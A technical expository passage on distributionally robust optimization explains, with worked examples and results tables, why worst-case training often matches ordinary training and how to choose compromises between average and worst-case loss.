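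Chen and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by validation because the amount of future contamination can't be determined from training data. In their simulated stock-ordering task, their method gave the best balance between average cost and variability when 10% or 20% of test cases were demand spikes. With no spikes, large values of $\varepsilon$ made the orders too conservative, and two of the competing methods did better.

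## Why can worst-case training produce the same classifier as ordinary training?

Worst-case training can fail to make a classifier more robust even when every label is correct. If the adversary can reweight examples freely and the score is the share of mistakes, the worst case depends only on how many mistakes a classifier makes, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. With large networks, a different problem arises because reweighting the training examples changes little once the network fits them all. In both cases, the model takes on the disadvantages of an uncertainty set without becoming more robust, which is a form of over-pessimism.

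### Counting mistakes

Training minimises a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, but people usually judge a classifier by its error rate. The error rate is the average of the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The first theorem of Hu and colleagues is about the 0–1 loss and holds for every f-divergence ball. The proof is short for the chi-squared divergence.

Suppose a classifier has error rate $R$ and the ball has radius $\delta$. All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary can give them all the same weight $r_1$, and give all correct answers the same weight $r_0$. Evening out the weights in this way leaves the expected loss unchanged and never increases the divergence. The weights must satisfy

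$$R\,r_1+(1-R)\,r_0=1,\qquad R\,(r_1-1)^2+(1-R)\,(r_0-1)^2\le\delta.$$

Solving the equation for $r_0$ and substituting it into the inequality gives $\frac{R}{1-R}(r_1-1)^2\le\delta$. The adversary picks the largest $r_1$ allowed, which is $1+\sqrt{\delta(1-R)/R}$. The worst-case error is $R\,r_1$, or

$$\min\Big\{1,\ R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}\Big\}.$$

The worst-case error rises with the error rate $R$ until it reaches 1 at $R=1/(1+\delta)$, where the adversary has taken all the weight away from the correct answers. It rises all the way to that point because the expression is concave and its slope there is still positive, at $(1+\delta)/2$. Below that error rate, a classifier with fewer mistakes therefore has a lower worst-case error. At $\delta=0.5$, error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case errors of about 31% and 48%, and every classifier with an error rate above two thirds has a worst-case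 error of 100%.

The formula ignores which people are misclassified. Suppose one classifier is wrong about everyone in a group making up 10% of the population and about nobody else, while another is wrong about 11% of every group. Their worst-case errors are 31% and 33%, so the first classifier ranks as better even though it misclassifies an entire group. The adversary can already single out individual mistakes wherever they occur, so the worst-case error is no higher when they all fall in one group.

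The other classifier would do much better under group DRO, because the adversary has to raise the weight of a whole group at once. The theorem does not cover sets that tie the weights of different examples together in this way, and the remedy Hu and colleagues propose relies on such a set. It does not cover Wasserstein balls either. With those, the adversary can push inputs across the decision boundary, so the worst case also depends on how close the correctly classified examples are to the boundary.

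*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of the 0–1 loss, its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples, is $\min\{1,R/\alpha\}$, where $R$ is the classifier's error rate. At $\alpha=0.1$, a classifier with 5% errors has a CVaR loss of 50%, and any classifier with at least 10% errors has one of 100%.

Their solution is to choose one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and no two of them are wrong about the same example. Each example then has at most a 20% chance of being misclassified, so CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ falls from 100% to 20%, while the average error stays at 10%. They train the classifiers by boosting, in which each new classifier is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. On four benchmark datasets, this did better on the worst-off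 examples than training a single deterministic model. The five-classifier example overstates the benefit of choosing at random, though, because a majority vote among the five would be right every time.

### Training with a smooth loss

Hu and colleagues' second theorem extends this result to the smooth loss used in training, provided that the learner knows the true training distribution and can choose any function as its model. The theorem also assumes a differentiable $f$ and a loss of a common type that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. For every input to which the worst-case distribution gives any probability, the robust model then predicts the most probable class under the training distribution, just as the best ordinary model does. At least one robust solution does the same for the remaining inputs.

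The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 60% and label 0 with probability 40%, but the robust model predicts 0. The model is the best response to the adversary's weights, so the adversary must have made label 0 more probable by giving it a higher weight than label 1. But a model that predicts 0 has a higher loss on label 1, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving some weight back to label 1. This would also make the weights more even, so the new distribution would still lie in the ball. The original weights were therefore not the worst case. At most, the adversary can make the two labels equally likely, which lowers the model's predicted probability of label 1 to 50%.

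A robust model can thus lose nearly all its confidence while the classes it predicts hardly change. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear model classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. Its average logistic loss was 0.31 after ordinary training and 0.68 after DRO, close to the 0.69 it would get by giving both classes a probability of 50% every time. The error rates were 13.3% and 13.7%.

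The third theorem applies to any finite training set and any model that is trained by gradients and outputs a single number, so it drops the assumptions of unlimited data and an unlimited model. Every point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training can settle if it uses a steeper loss. The slope of this loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by the adversary's weight for examples with that loss. The adversary gives more weight to higher losses, so the examples that the model fits worst influence training even more than they do under the original loss.

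With the KL divergence the adversary's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ shrinks as the radius grows. Let $m$ be the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the label and is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At $\gamma=1$, weight times slope is

$$(1+e^{-m})\cdot\frac{-e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-e^{-m},$$

which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. For a linear model, DRO with the logistic loss at this radius therefore has the same solutions as ordinary training with the exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, a badly misclassified example with a margin of −5 pulls on the model twice as hard as a borderline example with a margin of 0. Under the exponential loss it pulls 148 times as hard. A single wrong label can do a lot of damage at that rate.

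With unlimited data and model capacity, the logistic and exponential losses both lead to a classifier that predicts the most probable class, so Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still optimizes for the classifier that is best for the training distribution. In practice, with limited data or a simple model, DRO and ordinary training can produce different classifiers, and outliers influence DRO's more.

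The third theorem also covers regression, but its implication is different there. A regression model is usually trained and evaluated with the same loss, so a steeper loss can provide the intended robustness. In the earlier example with a single constant and squared loss, CVaR did change the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5. Outliers can still cause problems, and Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using f-divergence DRO for regression should check for them.

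### More mistakes and little protection

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL ball of radius 0.5 and 50 random splits into training and test data. They chose the strength of the penalty on large parameters by cross-validation. Besides average error, they measured the worst error that a more realistic shift of the same size could produce. In eight comparisons the shift changed the proportions of the classes, and in the other four it changed the proportions of subcategories within a class, such as the individual digits among the odd numbers. All figures are error rates in per cent.

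| Dataset and shift | Average, ordinary | Average, DRO | Under shift, ordinary | Under shift, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 |
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Fourclass, classes | 24.0 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, classes | 28.9 | 30.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
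| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 34.7 |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, subcategories | 19.0 | 20.6 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Satimage, subcategories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Letter, subcategories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| MNIST, subcategories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 |

DRO had the higher average error in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.5 points. Under the shifts, it did worse in nine, the same in one and better in two. The larger of its two gains, on the blood data, is uncertain because that result had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across splits.

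With a chi-squared ball of the same nominal radius, the differences were much smaller. Average error was higher with DRO in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by more than two points in only one. This divergence penalizes large weights on a few examples more heavily, so outliers have less influence. Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers explain DRO's poor results, but they did not test this by removing outliers.

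In the chi-squared results for the satellite images (satimage) with subcategories, DRO achieved a lower worst-case logistic loss than ordinary training (0.69 compared with 0.86), as it was trained to do. But its average error was higher, at 41.1% compared with 36.4%. By the formula above, the worst-case errors are then about 76% for DRO and 70% for ordinary training, so DRO makes more mistakes even on the distributions it was trained to withstand.

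### Ordinary training on a different population

The first theorem does not apply to sets that tie weights together, such as those of group DRO, but their solutions are still closely related to those of ordinary training. Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* that every local minimum of a DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the distributions in the set. At a stationary point, the gradient is zero.

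The proof for a finite set is by contradiction. If no mixture had a zero gradient, some small change to the model would lower the loss on every distribution at once. The highest loss would then fall too, so the model could not have been a minimum. The result extends to infinite sets under a condition that holds whenever the examples lie in a bounded region, as images do.

With convex losses, a stationary point of the mixture is also its minimum, so a learner who knew the right mixture could rebalance the data and use ordinary training instead. In the earlier two-group example, group DRO matched ordinary training on equal shares of A and B. This equivalence can fail with nonconvex losses. Słowik and Bottou give two cost functions for which the DRO solution is a local *maximum* of the balanced average, so ordinary training on the balanced data would move away from it. They suspect that this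 seldom happens in large networks, but say that the evidence is incomplete.

They also prove a converse, which uses a version of DRO that subtracts a constant from each distribution's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\in\mathcal Q}\ \big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]-r_P\big\}.$$

Any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is also a local minimum of this problem for suitable constants $r_P$. In the two-group example, ordinary training gave a prediction of 0.1, with a loss of 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. With those two losses as the constants, 0.1 is also the DRO solution, because moving the prediction in either direction raises one group's loss above its constant. The ordinary model therefore counts as robust if a loss of 0.81 on group B is acceptable.

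The constants therefore determine how much a robust model differs from an ordinary one. Setting each $r_P$ to the lowest loss reachable on that distribution gives the regret criterion from the previous section. Słowik and Bottou recommend this choice for groups, but only after checking that the lowest reachable losses are acceptable. If even the best possible model for a group is poor, they advise finding the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, before using DRO.

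### Networks that fit every training example

A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit all the examples in many different ways. The average and worst-group objectives then hardly differ. Słowik and Bottou point out that the outcome depends on what leads training to one of these models rather than another.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) works out which model gradient descent selects. It covers every method that gives each example a weight at each step and adjusts the model to lower the weighted average loss. This class includes fixed weights, CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO.

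For a linear model with squared loss, one step with learning rate $\eta$ and weights $q_i$ is

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\big(\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Each step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, so the total change stays within the span of the $n$ inputs, however the weights vary. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that span fits all the data. Training that drives the loss to zero must therefore reach that point, although the weights affect the path it takes.

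Two examples with three features are enough to show this. Let the first input be $(1,0,1)$ with answer 1, and the second $(0,1,1)$ with answer 0. The parameters $(1,0,0)$, $(0,-1,1)$ and infinitely many others fit both examples perfectly. Gradient descent from zero always ends at $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, whether the first example carries half the weight or 1% of it.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balance the classes, and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

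For networks, the theorem needs stronger assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and extremely wide, with a smooth activation function. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training.
- The weights on the examples settle down to positive constants.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues indefinitely.

Under these conditions, and with squared loss, the reweighted network and the ordinary one give nearly the same output on every input of bounded size. The gap between their outputs shrinks at least as fast as $\text{width}^{-1/4}$, so making the networks 16 times as wide halves the bound on the gap.

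With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, because the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Their direction still converges to that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin on the training examples. That direction doesn't depend on the weights on the examples either. The theory for wide networks doesn't apply here unless a penalty keeps the parameters finite.

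CVaR may not satisfy the assumption about the weights, because at each step it gives no weight to examples outside the worst fraction. The argument for linear models with squared loss still applies to CVaR if training brings every loss to zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will happen.

Real networks are not infinitely wide, and they can learn new features in ways that a nearly linear model cannot. Under standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' results fit the theory on CelebA and MultiNLI but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO clearly helped the worst group even though the network fitted nearly all the training data. The theorem helps explain why reweighting often fails in large networks, but it doesn't prove that reweighting must fail in them.

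### Making the weights count

A penalty on large parameters can make the solution depend on the weights, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network trained with the penalty still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the ordinary network trained without it by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

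In the example with two inputs, a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on top of half the squared error gives these predictions for the first example, whose correct answer is 1:

| Penalty strength $\mu$ | First example has 50% of the weight | First example has 10% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

At $\mu=1$ the weights matter a great deal, but the model no longer fits the data. This is why group DRO needed such strong penalties in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. These penalties worsen the fit to the training data, but average accuracy on new data can fall much less, as it did on Waterbirds.

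Early stopping works because the weights affect which classifiers training passes through before it converges. Zhai and colleagues accept that it helps on some easy tasks but doubt that it is a general solution, since broad benchmark studies found that worst-case training improved little on ordinary training even with early stopping.

Changing the loss is another option. When a model is confidently right with margin $m$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, so multiplying an example's weight by 100 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\log 100\approx4.6$. Training pushes all margins towards infinity, so a fixed difference of 4.6 stops mattering. If the loss falls like $1/m^2$ instead, a weight of 100 has the effect of dividing the margin by 10, and that ratio persists however long training lasts. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which such a loss made the final linear classifier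 depend on the weights.

The same logic applies to adjusting the model's outputs. Ganesh Ramachandra Kini and co-authors showed in 2021 that dividing each class's output by its own constant changes the final classifier, while adding a constant affects only how training proceeds.

The remaining option is to change the training examples and the starting point, which determine the result, instead of the weights. In the example with two inputs, a model that starts at $(1,0,0)$ already fits the data and stays there. Pretraining on a large dataset could help robustness by starting the model from better features.

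Stronger penalties and different losses address the failure to gain robustness, but they do not reduce the drop in average accuracy that robustness can bring. They can reintroduce that drop, because a model that responds to the weights may again give up accuracy on common cases to improve on rare ones. They also do not help determine which shifts are realistic.

The equivalence results for large networks do not apply to a model that is too simple to fit the data. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Ordinary training classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. DRO does change the classifier here, but it lowers accuracy on the majority by 14 points to raise accuracy on the minority by 24. The DRO classifier makes fewer mistakes overall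 only if the minority makes up more than 37% of future cases.

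## When is the loss unavoidable, and can a middle course be chosen?

A robust model has to give up average performance only if no single model does best on every distribution in the uncertainty set. Słowik and Bottou's linear classifier involved such a trade-off, which a more flexible model might have avoided. Where a trade-off remains, the first steps from the ordinary model toward the robust one usually lower average performance only a little, while the last steps lower it much more. A compromise between the two can therefore keep much of the protection with a fraction of the loss in average performance.

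### When one model is best everywhere

In the two-group example, the model could predict only a single constant. If it is also given a feature that identifies each case's group, it can predict 0 for group A and 1 for group B, with no loss on either. Ordinary training and group DRO both produce this model. The same holds whenever the features reveal the group and the model is flexible enough to treat each group separately, because lowering one group's loss then does not raise another's.

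A feature that identifies the group only some of the time reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The table assumes that the feature is equally accurate for both groups and that the model can make a different prediction for each value of the feature.

| Accuracy of the feature | Average loss, ordinary | Average loss, group DRO | Price of robustness | Worst-group loss, ordinary | Worst-group loss, group DRO |
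|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 95% feature, even the robust model has a lower average loss than the ordinary model has with the 80% feature. This fits the CLIP results, where group DRO lowered average accuracy less for the stronger version than for the weaker one on all three datasets.

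Duchi and Namkoong give a condition that does not involve groups. If one model is no more likely than any other to have a loss above any given threshold, it minimises the worst-case loss for every f-divergence and every radius. In linear regression, this happens when the true relationship is linear and the noise at each input is symmetric with a single peak, or when the inputs and the answer are jointly normal. In these cases, with unlimited data, robustness to reweighting does not increase average loss.

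### Where the conflict comes from

A model that is too simple can create a trade-off between common and rare cases that a more flexible model would avoid. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, the answer depends linearly on five features, but the first feature has a stronger effect when its value exceeds 1.645, which happens in 5% of cases. Because the slope depends only on that value, a model with a separate slope above 1.645 could fit every case, but a linear model has to compromise between the two slopes. As the radius grew, the 90th percentile of the robust model's losses fell and its average loss rose slightly.

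Hidden groups cause a conflict that no model can avoid. In another simulation, Duchi and Namkoong drew a 10% minority independently of the features, so the features did not indicate who belonged to it. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help here. Resolving the conflict would require recording group membership or finding a feature related to it.

Other conflicts come from features that predict well only on average, such as the background in Waterbirds. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and the model can identify the bird from its shape 90% of the time, whatever the background. When shape and background disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the shape. The most accurate classifier therefore uses only the background, and is right 95% of the time but wrong about every bird on an unusual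 background. A classifier that uses only shape is right 90% of the time in every group, so robustness lowers average accuracy by five points.

If the model could judge shape correctly 99% of the time, shape would be the better predictor even when shape and background disagreed. Ordinary training and group DRO would then choose the same classifier, with 99% accuracy in every group. In this example, the model cannot infer the group from the background alone, because the group also depends on the kind of bird, which the model is trying to predict.

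### Learning the worst case from limited data

Even when one model is best everywhere, training has to find it from a finite sample, and a worst-case objective can make this much harder. Duchi and Namkoong study f-divergences whose function $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ for large $t$, with $k>1$. A smaller $k$ penalises extreme weights less, which makes the uncertainty set larger. They prove that with $n$ examples, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order

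$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}\log n,\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from the logarithm.

The rates are slow because of rare cases. An event with probability $1/n$ is missing from about 37% of samples of size $n$, and those samples contain no data on the loss when it occurs. Multiplying the event's probability by $t$ uses about $t^k/n$ of the adversary's allowance, so the adversary can raise that probability to roughly $n^{-1/k_*}$. The table omits constants and logarithms.

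| $k$ | $k_*$ | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Weight the adversary can give a one-in-a-thousand event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-squared) | 2 | 4 times as much | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times as much | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 64 times as much | 32% |

The chi-squared ball thus keeps the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, while sets that allow more extreme weights can require far more data. These rates are for the hardest problems. For a fixed problem that is smooth enough, Duchi and Namkoong show that the parameter error shrinks at the usual rate.

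The theorem is about worst-case loss, but limited data can also raise the average loss. Duchi and Namkoong note that robust training may estimate the parameters less precisely than least squares does, even when both would reach the same model with unlimited data. Part of a measured increase in average loss under robust training may therefore be estimation error, which more data would reduce, while the conflict between groups A and B persists at any sample size.

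### Why a little robustness is cheap

In the two-group example, moving the constant from 0.1 to 0.2 improves group B by 17 units for each unit of average loss, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 improves group B by only about 1.6 units.

The same pattern appears in any problem with smooth losses. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss and $S(\theta)$ a measure of fragility, such as the loss of the worst group. The ordinary model $\theta_0$ minimises $L$, so the slope of $L$ is zero there. For a small step $v$,

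$$L(\theta_0+v)\approx L(\theta_0)+\tfrac12 v^\top Hv,\qquad S(\theta_0+v)\approx S(\theta_0)+g^\top v,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ and $g$ is the gradient of $S$. The step that minimises $L+\varepsilon S$ is $v=-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$. It raises the average loss by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,g^\top H^{-1}g$ and lowers the fragility by $\varepsilon\,g^\top H^{-1}g$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the benefit but cuts the cost to a quarter.

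The argument fails if $g=0$, because a small step then brings no benefit. It also requires a smooth measure of performance, and accuracy isn't smooth. In the bird example with 90% accurate shape judgements, switching from background to shape lowers average accuracy by all five points at once. Choosing between the two classifiers at random gives intermediate results, but each point of average accuracy lost then brings the same improvement, so small steps are no more efficient than large ones.

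### Robust training as a trade-off with spread

When the radius is small, DRO itself makes this kind of trade-off. For a smooth f-divergence ball of radius $\delta$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{f''(1)}}.$$

The adversary changes each example's weight in proportion to its loss minus the average loss, so it can raise the weighted average loss more when losses vary more. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the second term is $\sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, and the formula is exact if no weight reaches zero. The earlier formula for the worst-case error rate, $R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$, is a special case, because $R(1-R)$ is the variance of the 0–1 loss.

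In the two-group example, the losses have a standard deviation of $0.3\,(1-2c)$ for a constant $c$ up to 0.5. The best constant is $0.1+0.3\sqrt\delta$ until it reaches 0.5.

| Radius $\delta$ | Constant | Average loss | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1.78 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

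The standard deviation falls by 0.06 from each row to the next, while the average loss rises by 0.01, then 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. These points form a frontier, since no constant has both a lower average loss and a lower standard deviation than any of them.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend this analysis from smooth f-divergences to other uncertainty sets. They define a decision's worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which its worst-case expected loss rises when the set starts to grow from the training distribution alone:

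$$S=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{g(\varepsilon)}.$$

$V(\varepsilon)$ is the worst-case expected loss over a set of size $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, DRO approximately minimises the average loss plus $g(\varepsilon)S$, where $S$ is a measure of sensitivity that depends on the set. The factor $g(\varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for smooth f-divergences and $\varepsilon$ for the other sets below. The sensitivity measures here omit constant factors.

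| Uncertainty set | What the sensitivity measures |
|---|---|
| Smooth f-divergence ball | Standard deviation of the loss |
| Total variation ball | Highest loss minus lowest loss |
| Weights of at most $1+\varepsilon$, which gives CVaR with $\alpha=1/(1+\varepsilon)$ | Average loss minus lowest loss |
| Training distribution blended with CVaR's set at a fixed $\alpha$ | CVaR minus average loss |
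| Wasserstein ball with $p=1$ | Largest rise in loss per unit of distance moved |

The third row is surprising because people use CVaR to protect the cases with the highest losses. But when $\alpha$ is close to 1, CVaR differs from the average only by leaving out a few of the lowest losses, so its sensitivity depends on how low those losses are and not directly on how high the highest ones are.

Gotoh and colleagues simulated an inventory problem with 100 demand figures, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10 nine times out of ten and from one with a mean of 100 otherwise. Minimising the average cost led to an order of 24 units. A chi-squared ball of size 1.7 raised the order to 44 and reduced the largest losses. CVaR with $\alpha$ of about 0.69 instead lowered the order from 24 to 18 and increased the largest losses. Measured by standard deviation, the CVaR order was less robust than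 the one that minimised average cost.

Along the frontier for the chi-squared ball, profit fell sharply for small reductions in sensitivity. Ordinary optimisation gave an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. A set of size 0.114 reduced the sensitivity by 10%, to 190, and the profit by 22%, to 10.3. Increasing the size to 1.7 reduced the sensitivity only to 186, while the profit fell to 3.3. Someone who sees these figures can choose a size near 0.114, or decide that robustness is not worth the lost profit.

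Gotoh and colleagues also changed the problem by adding a contract under which the supplier takes back unsold goods for 0.75 each in return for an upfront fee. At an order of 44, the contract lowered the sensitivity from 186 to 178 and left the expected profit unchanged at 3.3. The fee equalled the expected refund, though they accept that a real supplier would probably charge more. Adding a better feature to a classifier similarly improves the available trade-offs, rather than choosing among the existing ones.

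The frontier shows how much average performance is lost for robustness, but it does not address over-pessimism, because a decision can have low sensitivity to a shift that will never happen. The analysis is also limited to small uncertainty sets, and two models can rank differently under a large shift.

### Blending the average and the worst case

A more direct way to choose a middle course is to put both objectives into one formula. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, minimise

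$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\theta\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],$$

where $\hat P$ is the training distribution and $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Here $\theta$ is a weight, and the expected losses depend on the model or decision being chosen. At $\theta=0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\theta=1$ it is DRO.

The blend is a DRO problem with a smaller uncertainty set, consisting of the mixtures $(1-\theta)\hat P+\theta Q$. It protects against populations in which a share $\theta$ of cases follows some distribution in $\mathcal Q$ and the rest follow the training distribution. This reduces over-pessimism if only part of the population can change. A blend is especially useful for sets with no radius to adjust. Kuhn and colleagues point out that sets defined by moments, such as the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, have no radius, and neither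 does the set used in group DRO.

With group DRO's uncertainty set, the objective is a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst-group loss. In the two-group example, the best constant is $0.1+0.9\,\theta$ until it reaches 0.5, where $\theta$ is the weight on the worst-group loss. A weight of 0.11 gives a constant of 0.2, a weight of 0.33 gives 0.4, and any weight above 0.44 gives the same model as full group DRO. A practitioner who tried only 0.5 and 1 would wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

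Tsang and Shehadeh prove that the uncertainty set grows steadily with $\theta$ if $\mathcal Q$ contains the training distribution and every mixture of it with another member of $\mathcal Q$. Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls meet this condition. They also prove that the optimal value of the blended problem changes continuously with $\theta$, so trying a grid of values will not miss a sudden jump. This value is concave in $\theta$, so it rises fastest at first. They therefore advise choosing $\theta$ below one half for a level of conservatism halfway between the two extremes.

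That advice measures conservatism by the model's guaranteed value, which can differ greatly from its average loss. In the two-group example, the guaranteed value rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and is halfway there at $\theta=0.13$, where the average loss is 0.104, less than a tenth of the way. The guarantee looks most pessimistic relative to the actual loss where robustness raises that loss least.

They also showed that, under mild conditions, some intermediate $\theta$ gives an unbiased estimate of the best achievable expected cost, because ordinary optimisation underestimates this cost on average and DRO often overestimates it. They tested this on a stock-ordering problem with ten observations per sample. When the uncertainty set contained all distributions with the observed mean and variance, every positive $\theta$ gave a less biased estimate than ordinary optimisation. With three other sets,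 including a Wasserstein ball, this was true only up to about $\theta=0.09$. A less biased estimate helps with planning but does not improve the chosen order.

Tsang and Shehadeh also report that some intermediate decisions had lower costs on new data than either extreme, in both the stock-ordering problem and a portfolio problem. However, Gotoh and colleagues, drawing on work by Henry Lam, warn that a robust decision is not guaranteed to beat the ordinary one on expected cost, and that any advantage is likely to be slight.

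### Averaging over the uncertainty set

Another idea is to minimise the average loss over the uncertainty set instead of the highest. For sets of distributions, this is the same as minimising the expected loss on their average, because expected loss is linear in the distribution. If group B's share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best constant is 0.5, as with group DRO. Narrowing that range to between 0 and 0.2 makes the best constant 0.1, as with ordinary training.

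Averaging has a real effect when the set contains changes to the inputs. Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, study linear regression with an input matrix $X$, answers $y$ and coefficients $\beta$. They minimise the squared error averaged over all perturbations $\Delta$ in a set $\mathcal U$:

$$\min_\beta\ \int_{\mathcal U}\lVert y-(X+\Delta)\beta\rVert_2^2\,d\Delta.$$

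If the set is a box in which each entry of $X$ can move by up to $\rho$ in either direction, positive and negative changes cancel out in the terms that are linear in $\Delta$. The squared changes average $\rho^2/3$ per entry. With $n$ examples, the problem becomes

$$\min_\beta\ \lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\frac{n\rho^2}{3}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2,$$

which is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. Bertsimas and Ma prove that other symmetric sets also lead to ridge regression, with different penalties.

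Averaging avoids the sudden drop in the coefficient that a large worst-case set can cause. Suppose the single input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the answer equals the input. The worst-case squared error over the box is $(|1-\beta|+\rho|\beta|)^2$ for every example, so the best coefficient is 1 for any $\rho$ below 1 and drops to 0 once $\rho$ exceeds 1. With averaging, the best coefficient is $3/(3+\rho^2)$, which declines gradually and is still 0.71 at $\rho=1.1$. But averaging is not always closer to ordinary training, because it also shrinks the coefficient when $\rho$ is below 1, where the worst-case method leaves it at 1.

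Bertsimas and Ma compared averaged and worst-case regression on ten public datasets, with noise drawn from four kinds of set at six strengths. The averaged method's squared error on test data was on average 0.4% to 0.9% lower than the worst-case method's, depending on the noise level. On simulated data, this advantage shrank as the number of examples or informative features grew.

The gain is small, and the test conditions favoured the averaged method. The noise was random, as that method assumes, and there was no damaging shift of the kind the worst-case method is meant to withstand. The test also left out regression without a penalty, so it does not show how much average accuracy either method gives up.

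### Setting a limit on the average loss

People who can say how much average performance they are willing to lose can build that limit into the problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le L(\theta_0)+\tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\tau$ is the allowed rise in average loss. In the two-group example, the solution is the constant $c=0.1+\sqrt\tau$, until $c$ reaches 0.5. Allowing a rise of 0.01 gives a constant of 0.2 and a worst-group loss of 0.64. Allowing a rise of 0.04 gives a constant of 0.3 and a worst-group loss of 0.49.

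A limit on average loss directly controls how much average performance is given up for robustness, at least on the training data. Held-out data can show whether the limit also holds for new cases. The limit does not identify which shifts are realistic, so a model may use all of the permitted increase in loss to protect against shifts that are unlikely to occur.

With convex losses, every limit on the average loss corresponds to some weight in the blended objective, but with neural networks, a weighted sum can miss useful models. Suppose training can produce three models, with average losses of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 and worst-group losses of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. No weighted sum selects the second model, because the first or the third always has a lower sum. Minimizing the worst-group loss while limiting the average loss to 0.08 selects the second model.

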